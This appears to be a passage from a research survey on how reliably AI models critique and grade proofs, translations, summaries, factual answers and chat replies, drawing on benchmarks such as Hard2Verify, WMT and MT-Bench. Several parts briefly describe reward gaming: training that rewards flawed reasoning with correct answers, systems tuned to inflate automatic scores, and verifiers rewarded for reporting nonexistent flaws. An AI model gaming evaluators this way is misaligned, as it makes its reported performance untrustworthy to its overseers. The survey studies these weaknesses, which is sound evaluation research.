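The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from models that are weak by current standards, and stronger models make subtler mistakes. The *Hard2Verify* benchmark uses 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts marked all 1,860 steps as right or wrong, taking an average of 90 minutes per solution before further rounds of review. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or left out a necessary justification.

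The benchmark counts a whole solution as flawed if even one step is wrong. Only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

| Critic | Wrong steps missed | Right steps rejected | Flawed solutions passed (of 158) | Correct solutions rejected (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 15 | 8 |
| o3 | 37.7% | 4.9% | 38 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 65 | 1 |
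| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 126 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.9% | 1.6% | 132 | 1 |

The weak critics raise very few false alarms because they approve nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B had done respectably on *ProcessBench*, but here it approved 132 of the 158 flawed solutions. When asked directly for the first wrong step, it identified that step in only two.

Many errors that critics miss are gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases and left one out. The open model Seed-OSS-36B approved both steps. Each statement may look fine to a critic that doesn't check for missing steps or cases.

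GPT-5 was good at telling whether a solution had a flaw but less good at finding it. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the published scores imply that it correctly identified the first mistake in only 107 of them. It was right to reject the other 41, but it either objected to a sound step or missed the first mistake and caught a later one.

False alarms would also matter more if most of the proofs being checked were correct. If a user had 100 proofs and 90 were correct, then at the rates in the table GPT-5 would catch about 9 of the 10 flawed proofs but reject about 13 correct ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. This estimate is rough because the false alarm rate is based on only 42 correct solutions, and the true rate could be from about 7% to 28%. The rate would probably also be lower on easier problems.

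Giving the critic more time to reason helped. On the benchmark's measure of balanced performance, which is low if either kind of error is common, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, since a model that misses a gap in one quick attempt will often miss it in others.

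The graders in Luong and colleagues' study had an easier job, because they had a reference solution and a marking guide for each problem. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between automatic and human marks on this kind of proof, but notes that the automatic marks can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. When experts marked two full sets of proofs without knowing the automatic marks, their marks agreed closely with the automatic ones. Both studies still treat expert marks as the standard. A high correlation can also hide individual mistakes, particularly if it is calculated from each model's average mark, because a proof marked too high and another marked too low can then cancel out.

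Luong and colleagues have also released 1,000 human-graded solutions to hard problems so that others can test graders. They sorted the solutions into four groups of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. A lenient grader that marked every solution correct would therefore be right only about a quarter of the time.

Human marks are less certain for reasoning than for answers. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people independently marked solutions to 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained faulty logic. Sometimes the second marker rejected a solution because they didn't know of a theorem it cited. Coin flips would agree 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so mathematical arguments can be almost as hard to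 label as subjective tasks. The sample is small, and such disagreements usually have a right answer that the markers could find with more work. Even so, some of a model's apparent mistakes in checking proofs may be errors in the human labels.

### How automatic marking improved models' checking

Much of the progress since 2024 probably comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, and a program compares the final answers with an answer key or runs tests on the code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that passed. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

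This training doesn't grade the checking itself, but can improve it as a side effect. A model that notices and fixes a mistake partway through a solution is more likely to reach the right answer, so training strengthens the habit. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models write phrases like "let me check" far more often than older models. The same habit is useful when the model reads someone else's solution.

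Comparisons between models support this explanation, but they are not controlled experiments. QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-32B come from the same company and are the same size, but only QwQ was built to reason at length. In the *ProcessBench* results above, QwQ found 61.4% of the first mistakes on OlympiadBench, compared with 25.3% for Qwen2.5. But QwQ also failed to pass 45.4% of the correct solutions, compared with 4.1% for Qwen2.5. Getting better at finding mistakes therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will accept correct solutions. The results for o1-mini show that a model can improve at both, though OpenAI may have trained it differently in other respects too.

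Training that relies on automatic marking rewards flawed reasoning when the final answer is right, as in the solutions described above. Among the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*, about half of the solutions that a program would mark correct contain such flaws.

The same weakness affects a cheap way of training models to score individual steps. Instead of people marking each step, a model continues the solution from that step many times, and the step gets a good label if the continuations often reach the right answer. But a wrong step can get a good label if the model tends to recover from it or guess the answer. Math-Shepherd, a checker trained this way, averaged 31.5 out of 100 on *ProcessBench*, while a model of the same size that Zheng and colleagues trained on steps marked by people averaged 56.5. The two models differ in other ways too, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning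 State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low score for a checker trained on automatic step labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding the exact error.

Proofs are even harder to mark automatically because most have no final answer to compare. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model that writes proofs, relies on a verifier to assess them. The flaws the verifier reports are also checked, which addresses the problem seen in GPT-5's 41 cases. Without this check, training could reward the verifier for rejecting a bad proof even if the flaw it reported did not exist.

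### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

A formal proof removes the need to trust whoever reads the steps. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, every definition, theorem and proof step is code, and a relatively small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Fatigue and fluent writing don't affect the result, and the program rejects a proof with a missing case even if every mathematician would be happy to fill it in.

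People can check a formal proof of any length without following the argument. They need to make sure that the theorem is the one intended, that its definitions are the usual ones, and that the proof doesn't assume anything it isn't allowed to. This takes expertise, but usually far less than following a long proof. It also helps if the theorem is famous and fits in one sentence, because many people will then look at the formal statement and could spot a mistake in it.

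Errors in the statement are a bigger worry when a theorem is new and obscure. Suppose someone writes a theorem about every whole number that is greater than 5 and less than 3. There are no such numbers, so a computer will accept a proof of whatever the theorem claims about them, and that proof will be correct but useless. Lean offers some protection, because if a mistake makes the statement false, it can't be proved. The dangerous mistakes leave the statement true but make it easier to prove than the intended one, or change what it is about.

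Language models make mistakes when they restate mathematics. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rewrite statements in the language of a neighbouring field. For example, every vector space has a basis, but vector spaces are a special case of more general objects called modules, many of which have no basis. A faithful rewrite in terms of modules therefore has to add the condition that makes them vector spaces. When the models moved to the more general language, 60.6% of their rewrites covered too many objects. Instructing the models to state every required condition raised the share of rewrites that included the restricting condition to 89.2%, but it also led them to repeat the condition where the vocabulary already implied it.

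These rewrites were in ordinary prose, whereas Lean would require the author to specify what kind of object each statement is about. Some of the statements that became too broad also happened to remain true. The 60.6% figure therefore doesn't carry over to formal proofs. However, Wang and colleagues cite separate research showing that a formal statement can pass Lean's basic checks while omitting a condition or changing what the statement covers. Someone still has to compare the formal version with the original, and they could miss something, as in any ordinary critique.

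Suppose a formal proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is much stronger than a set of tests, which could usually try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and it doesn't show that the program gives the right results, since a program that did nothing would never have a memory error.

To prove that a program gives the right results, someone has to write down what "right" means. This is easy to get wrong even for a program that sorts a list. If the only requirement is that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The output must also be required to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof checker won't detect that this second requirement is missing, but a person or model reading the requirements might.

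## What is hard about critiquing translations, summaries and factual answers?

Translations, summaries and factual answers fall between code that must pass tests and chat replies that must please the reader in how objectively they can be judged. A critic can compare a translation with the original, a summary with the article, and a factual answer with the facts. But most texts have many good translations and many good summaries, so these comparisons can't always settle whether something is a flaw.

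| Task | Flaws that a comparison can settle | Matters of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong meaning, missing or added content, the wrong dialect or script | Whether a phrase is awkward, how freely to treat a joke or idiom |
| Summary | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't contain | What to include, how to order and phrase it |
| Factual answer | A wrong name, date or number | How much detail and context to give |

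The evidence only partly supports the expectation that model critics would do well on the middle column and badly on the last, because models also miss many flaws that anyone who knew both languages could confirm.

### Marking the errors in a translation

Many professional annotators use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which they highlight each error, name its type and rate its severity. In the usual version, a major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error 1 and a punctuation error 0.1, so a lower score is better.

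Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, use a short example. The Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" means "We don't speak Italian", but the translation is "I don't speak Spanish!" An annotator might mark it like this:

| Marked words | In the original | Type | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Italian | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
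| I | we | Mistranslation | Minor | 1 |
| ! | full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 6.1. Anyone who reads Italian can confirm all three errors, but their severity is a matter of judgement. An annotator who found the same errors but rated the change from "we" to "I" as major would give a total of 10.1.

The scheme also gives a sensible result for the two bad translations of the sentence about Milhaud's suite in *CRITICEVAL*. The one with the flute has one major mistranslation and loses 5 points. The one with the trombone and the quartet has two and loses 10. This fits the reference critique, which rates the first slightly higher.

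*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professional annotators on English-German and Chinese-English translations. The table gives F1 scores, where a match means that a model and an annotator marked overlapping words and gave the error the same type, or the same severity in the last two rows.

| Error | Two people | A model and a person |
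|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 |
| Any major error | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Any minor error | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |

People agreed about twice as often on mistranslations as on awkward wording, which fits the idea that mistranslation is closer to a matter of fact. The models did almost as well as people on mistranslations but much worse on omissions, which are just as easy to confirm against the original. A mistranslated word appears in the translation, where a critic can question it, but to find a missing clause the critic has to look for each part of the original in the translation. The critics of olympiad proofs had similar trouble with missing cases.

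Three of the four models ran with little or no reasoning, so newer models that reason more may find more omissions. Mistranslation was also the most common type of error, which made it easier to match by luck than rarer types.

The difficulty with minor errors matters more as translations improve, because minor errors then make up most of the difference between systems. It is also hard to tell when a translation has no errors. On a larger set of translations from 2025, two people's F1 for identifying error-free passages was 0.47, and the models' was between 0.05 and 0.37. WMT (2026), a yearly conference that runs machine translation contests, has added a separate task for this.

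### Whole systems and single passages

Language model judges are much better at helping a developer choose between two translation systems than at telling a user whether one translated letter is right. The developer needs to know which system is better on average, and a judge that scores some passages too high and others too low can still get the average about right.

At WMT in 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared judges with human annotators at both levels. For whole systems, they measured how closely a judge's certainty about which of two systems is better matched people's certainty. For single passages, they counted how often the judge and a person reached the same verdict on two translations, with "equally good" as a possible verdict. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces some of the 2026 results. The 2026 measure for single passages is how closely differences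 between the judge's scores track differences between people's scores. On all these measures, higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

| Year | Judge | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| 2025 | Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| 2025 | chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| 2026 | chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |

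The program chrF scores a translation by counting how many short sequences of letters it shares with a human translation, without considering meaning. In 2025, chrF beat every general-purpose language model at judging translations of single passages. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and suggest several possible causes, including that the passages were harder and longer than in earlier years.

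Ties probably explain part of it. One of the control programs in the contest never saw the translations, so it had to call every pair equal. It scored 0.193, which means that people had called about 19% of the pairs equal. A judge that gave every translation a random score with many decimal places would almost never produce a tie and would be right on half of the other 81%, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored less than that, probably because it gave many translations the same round number, which the measure counts as wrong whenever people saw a difference. It is less likely that Claude 4 was worse than random at judging passages, because it was one of the best judges of whole systems.

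The 2026 measure penalizes round numbers less, and on it the language models score well above chrF even though they saw no human translation to compare with. The two years are hard to compare directly. The formula for chrF hasn't changed, yet its result for whole systems rose from 0.789 to 0.890, so the test must have become easier or the scoring more generous. The models' lead over chrF on whole systems shrank between the two years.

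Judges can also lose reliability when developers use them to train translation systems. Developers had tuned some systems in the 2025 contest to score well on automatic measures. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, the figure for COMET, a popular scoring model and a common target for tuning, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the figure for GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

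### Accurate but wrong for the reader

In the WMT data, model judges failed most clearly on Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official writing, instead of the required Egyptian dialect. The annotators had instructions to score such translations zero, and they did so with near-perfect agreement. Almaghout and colleagues gave the models the same instruction, but the models scored these translations highly because the meaning was right.

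Lavie and colleagues tested whether judges could identify catastrophic translations, defined as those that people had scored below 10 out of 100. On Egyptian Arabic, the second human annotator had an F1 of 98%, compared with 84% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude 4. The models were only eight points and one point ahead of a control program that never saw the translations, which got 76%, the score for flagging everything. They beat the control by much more on Serbian, where the usual fault was using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Both models scored over 70%, compared with 86% for the second annotator and 8% for the control.

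Scoring the text zero is a convention, since an Egyptian reader would understand most of it. But whether a text is in the requested dialect is close to a matter of fact, so the wrong dialect is another flaw that people can confirm and that models often missed.

Translations of memes are hard to critique because a good one may have to depart from the original wording, and a critic that doesn't know the meme can't tell when a literal version has lost the joke. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) had AI translators work from Russian into English with different kinds of help, including an analysis of what each meme meant. People ranked the translations made with this analysis well above those made without help. Three specialised scoring models tended to reverse this order, giving higher scores to versions that stayed close to the Russian. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent general-purpose model,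 judged whole texts, and on average its rankings were also unrelated or opposed to the human ones.

### Have translation judges reached the human level?

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) ranked human annotators alongside automatic judges of translation, evaluating both in the same way. The best automatic judges often ranked level with the humans or above them.

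*Hy-MT3* reports a similar result. Ten annotators with degrees in English and Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Experts then revised the annotators' scores, and the average became the standard. By that standard, TransRubric chose the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten people, who averaged 54.7%, even though using the annotators' own scores should have favoured them. But these figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the translations were probably too similar in quality for anyone to do well.

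The report also says that TransRubric is far more consistent than people, because its scores for a translation varied by 3.3 points on average and people's by 15.6. This comparison is unfair, since the first figure comes from running one judge ten times and the second from ten different people, whose differing standards add variation.

Almaghout and colleagues found less favourable results for the models when they compared scores in 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, such as news or fiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people clearly better than people agreed with each other in 8 combinations and clearly worse in 20. The other three models fell short of human agreement in 23 to 32. The four models were not the strongest available in 2026.

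People are also still better than automatic systems at locating errors. In the 2025 contest, the best automatic system had an average F1 of 13% for marking the same characters as the first annotator, compared with 47% for a second annotator. However, four languages inflate the human average. In these languages, which include Egyptian Arabic, many translations were wrong from beginning to end, and annotators marked everything. Across the other ten language pairs with a second annotator, the averages are about 10% for the best system and 27% for the second annotator. For English to Japanese, the second annotator scored only 12%, and one automatic system scored 10%.

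In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) suggest that annotators often disagree about translation errors because they are in a hurry, rather than because errors are largely a matter of taste. They had 13 professional translators re-examine English-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest without time pressure.

| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Serious errors |
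|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators, same method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The professionals marked about seven times as many errors as the original annotators, and about eight times as many serious ones. They may have been too strict in some cases, but the in-house evaluators, who followed the original annotators' method, also found far more errors. If the official labels miss most of the errors, a judge that reports four real errors in a passage will appear to have invented three of them. A judge that matches such labels is about as good as a hurried annotator, and may still miss errors that a careful professional would find.

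The careful annotations also show how much depends on taste even when experts agree on the errors. Popov and colleagues could rank the translations in two ways using the same experts' work. Averaging the experts' marks for accuracy and fluency put the human translation almost level with the best machine system, at 83.94 and 83.87. Adding up penalties for errors put the human translation third, because the machine translations had fewer or less serious errors, though they read less naturally. Which translation is better therefore depends on how much a reader minds stilted prose.

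A trusted human translation helps a critic less than an answer key does in mathematics, partly because the translation may be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the human references in WMT contests from 2022 to 2024. Annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the languages. The human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. In the 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues found that when the human references were poor, letter-matching programs such as chrF agreed less with people about whole systems, by about 0.15. Agreement fell by only 0.03 for GPT-4.1, which judged without a reference.

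### Faithful summaries and good ones

Suppose an article says that a factory in Leeds will close in June and that 300 people will lose their jobs. A summary that gives the month as July is unfaithful, and a critic can confirm this by checking the article. A summary that leaves out the 300 jobs is faithful, but readers may disagree about whether the omission matters. A third summary might add that Leeds is in the north of England. This is true but isn't in the article, and whether it counts as a flaw depends on whether the instructions allow outside knowledge.

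*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models score the news summaries in SummEval on faithfulness (called consistency in SummEval), relevance, coherence and fluency. It paired models trained to reason at length with similar models that answer directly. The table gives Kendall's tau with human scores, which is the share of pairs of items that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, a tau of 0.4 would mean agreement on 70% of pairs. Each cell lists the reasoning model first.

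| Reasoning model / direct model | Faithfulness | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 0.565 / 0.331 | 0.303 / 0.446 | 0.381 / 0.462 | 0.157 / 0.356 |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.228 / 0.293 | 0.322 / 0.437 | 0.380 / 0.487 | 0.330 / 0.284 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.540 / 0.449 | 0.304 / 0.404 | 0.293 / 0.372 | 0.281 / 0.348 |
| R1 Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.251 / 0.312 | 0.128 / 0.364 | 0.169 / 0.142 | 0.148 / 0.094 |
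| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o-mini | 0.242 / 0.430 | 0.311 / 0.370 | 0.482 / 0.321 | 0.311 / 0.263 |

Faithfulness is easier to check than coherence or relevance, but on average these ten models were hardly better at judging it. Their average agreement with people is 0.36 on faithfulness, 0.35 on coherence, 0.34 on relevance and 0.26 on fluency. The two highest figures in the table are for faithfulness, so some models can judge it comparatively well, but o3-mini judged coherence better than faithfulness.

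Tau may understate how well models judge faithfulness if most summaries are faithful and deserve the same top mark. Some human labels may also be wrong, as in the datasets that Atasoy and colleagues rechecked.

Relevance is harder to judge because the article doesn't indicate which facts matter. Pyramid, an older method that Larionov and colleagues mention, addresses this by collecting several human summaries of the same text and looking for information that they share. If four out of five people mention the 300 jobs, a summary that omits them has probably left out something important. The result is still opinion, but it comes from several people who summarized this article, so a judge has something definite to compare a new summary with.

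### Does longer reasoning make a better judge?

On mathematics, models trained to reason at length were much better critics than similar models that weren't. Larionov and colleagues found no such general advantage on summaries. They compared five pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, and in every pair the reasoning model agreed less with people about relevance. Results for the other three qualities were mixed. DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen reasoning model were better than their non-reasoning counterparts at judging faithfulness, but the other three reasoning models were worse, although the paper describes faithfulness as a particular strength of reasoning models. The comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini is rough because OpenAI hasn't said how the two models are related.

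Translation gave a similar result for the open models. On English to German, DeepSeek R1's scores for single passages had a correlation of 0.364 with human scores, against 0.490 for DeepSeek V3, and the three smaller reasoning models correlated less well than their non-reasoning counterparts on every language pair. The exception was o3-mini, whose correlation rose from 0.471 at low reasoning effort to 0.577 at high effort on English to German, and from 0.491 to 0.568 on Chinese to English. More effort made no difference to its results on summaries.

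The instructions may explain this contrast. The translation judges had to list errors before the score was calculated, so they could use extra reasoning to search for errors, whereas the summary judges scored each quality directly. Thinking longer can help a critic notice a missing clause, but a critic has much less to work out when deciding whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4 for relevance. These models date from early 2025, and training for reasoning models has changed a lot since, so the result is better evidence about where reasoning helps than about how well current models judge.

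The choice of model mattered much less when comparing whole translation systems. Every model in the study, including those with 8 billion parameters, picked the better of two systems at least 90% of the time.

### Factual answers with and without a key

A grader with a trusted answer only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing. If the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened and the trusted answer is 1889, the grader can mark "1889" right and "1899" wrong without knowing any history. Gemini 2.5 Pro made very few mistakes when it compared mathematical answers with trusted ones, and short factual answers are probably about as easy to compare when they are this clear.

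Some answers are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the answer key is "1889". "The late 1880s" is true but vague, and the key doesn't specify how precise an answer has to be. "1889, for the Olympic Games" has the right year but adds a false reason, since the tower was built for a world's fair. A grader that only checks for a match with the key would accept it. Graders need rules for these cases, such as whether to penalise false additions, and two careful graders with different rules can give the same answer different marks. A short key also covers less of a long answer.

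Without an answer key, the grader depends on its own knowledge. In the basketball tests by Davidson and colleagues, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. As with proofs, false alarms become a bigger problem when most answers are right. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, a grader with these rates would reject about 9 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, so two thirds of its rejections would be mistaken.

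Search can supply facts that the critic doesn't know, which makes grading an answer more like checking a summary against an article. For the response about 1920s music in *CRITICEVAL*, a single search would have shown that "In the Mood" is from the wrong decade. But a search is unlikely to find a page saying that "King of the Jazz Band" doesn't exist, and it may well turn up *King of Jazz*, a film from 1930. The critic would have to notice that the film is a different work and, after finding no better match, decide that the title was invented.

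A long answer requires many of these decisions. Suppose a grader splits an answer into 20 claims, looks up each one and reaches the right verdict 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all 20 right for only about 36% of such answers. Most of the individual verdicts would still help someone decide which claims to check again. Looking up each claim doesn't show whether the answer covered the right things.

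## What is hard about critiquing chat replies and judging harm?

A critic often has no original text or list of facts that would settle how good a chat reply is. Someone who asks for advice on a difficult phone call may want a script, some sympathy or a reason not to call, and the critic has to guess which. Harm is also hard to judge because people from different backgrounds, or companies with different policies, can disagree about whether the same reply is harmful. But model judges also make mistakes on replies that are plainly bad or dangerous.

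### What goes into one preference

Two raters can sensibly disagree about which chat reply is better. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg and gets two replies. The first is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." The second opens with a friendly greeting, explains when to start the timer and how to cool the eggs, and wrongly adds that fresh eggs are easier to peel than old ones. An experienced cook might choose the first because it is short and correct. A beginner might choose the second because the extra steps are useful and the mistake hardly matters. If the raters record only which reply is better, nobody can tell whether they disagreed about correctness, helpfulness, length or tone.

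The instructions for MT-Bench leave room for this kind of disagreement. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked raters to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not to let length influence them. A rater who rewards detail will usually reward length too.

An overall score can also hide a large change in one quality. Huang and colleagues used a model to score emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, each from 1 to 10. The average fell by only 0.32 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44. Instructing GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score on that quality by 3.46 points, so it could hold back advice when asked.

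### How often judges agree with people

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 chose the same answer as a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and verdicts that GPT-4 changed when it saw the answers in the other order, which together make up about a third of the votes. If all of those count as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people, compared with 33% for guessing.

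Many of the comparisons were also easy, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were similar in quality and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Newer judges have hardly changed the headline figure. Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax M2.7, for example, came within two points of it in the 2026 tests described earlier. Judges don't have much room to improve, because if two people rate independently and agree 81% of the time, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match a single person at most about 89% of the time.

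Judges do much worse on long documents. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other texts that averaged about 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Across all models and settings, the judges matched the experts' verdicts 56% of the time. The researchers counted failures to give a verdict as mistakes, so not every miss was due to poor judgement.

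### Creative writing

On ordinary chat, a judge can often agree with people just by noticing which reply contains an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced *WritingPreferenceBench*, which removes most of that help. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts, such as poems, stories and advertisements. It excludes texts with serious errors and avoids pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity and style, and a pair was included only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

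On average, fourteen models chose the annotators' favourite from each pair 53.9% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro had the best result, 68.7% on the English pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. With 600 Chinese pairs, 42.0% is too far below 50% to be chance, so o3 probably had a consistent preference or bias that conflicted with the annotators' tastes.

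The annotators' choices were at least partly predictable, since RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reward model, predicted 81.8% of the English choices and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. The researchers attribute this to the model reasoning before it gives a score. That can't be the whole explanation, because two other reward models that also reason first reached only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and o3 also reasons at length.

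Chen and colleagues gave 263 of these creative pairs to newer judges, which were right 57.8% of the time on average. The same judges also had to say whether long solutions to reasoning problems ended in the right answer. Without an answer key, they were right 54.9% of the time, so they did no better on a task with a definite answer. With a key, they were right 81.7% of the time. Individual models differed in which task they did better on. GPT-5.2 was right on 71% of the solutions and 52.7% of the creative pairs, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on was right on 46% of the solutions and 64% of the pairs.

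### The order of the replies

Researchers measure position bias by counting how often a judge's preference changes when they swap the two replies. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in 24%. In one example about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first, and its explanation each time was that this answer was more detailed and covered more topics.

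When the order of the answers was swapped, judges gave the same verdict in 86% of cases on mathematics and coding but in only 42% on writing. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, so this difference does not by itself show that judges are more reliable on mathematics. In a separate test with ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer 14 times out of 20. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and was then shown its own solution as a reference, the number of failures fell to 3.

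The usual correction for position bias is to have the judge compare the replies in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops a reply from winning because of its position, but it doesn't help the judge recognise the better reply. Chen and colleagues' results for creative writing show the difference. The last column below can be calculated from the other two by counting each pair of conflicting verdicts as one right and one wrong.

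| Judge | Preferences that changed with the order | Right choice, average of both orders | Right choice when the preference stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.7% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |

Kimi-K2.6 rarely gave conflicting verdicts on the same pair, but it was right only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on most pairs, but it chose well on the 100 or so where its verdicts agreed. A developer who treats conflicting verdicts as ties would get fewer verdicts from DeepSeek than from Kimi, but better ones. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that showing GPT-4 a few examples of good judgements raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% but left its agreement with people about the same.

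### Longer replies

Length bias is harder to measure, because longer replies often contain more useful information. Zheng and colleagues therefore took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had a model make replies wordier without adding information, then asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer. The extra words changed a model's win rate by no more than about two percentage points.

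So wordiness alone may no longer be a serious problem, but judges can still mistake broad coverage for a good answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The reply is about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it is general software instructions and only a few sentences address the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

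Developers can compare replies of similar length, or estimate statistically how a judge would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. Either method can overcorrect, because a longer reply is sometimes better, as it was for the beginner with the egg. Controlling for length also doesn't make a judge better at recognizing good writing. The texts in *WritingPreferenceBench* were roughly similar in length, and most judges still did little better than guessing.

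### Clear violations and contested cases

A written policy can settle many questions of harm. If it forbids working instructions for a bomb, a critic only has to check whether the reply contains them. Models can agree closely with people on narrow questions like this. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude model judged whether replies gave practical help with a harmful request. Its agreement with a human annotator on 185 replies was high, with a kappa of 0.86.

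Broader questions lead to more disagreement. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 model judges which of two replies was safer, and the judges matched the human verdict 62–71% of the time. They did best on child sexual abuse material, at 66–78%, and worst on self-harm, at 47–59%. Human disagreement can't explain the gap on abuse material, because the two specialists who labelled those pairs agreed 97% of the time. The instructions may explain part of the gap, because when two replies were equally safe, the researchers encouraged people to pick the better-quality one but told the models to call a tie.

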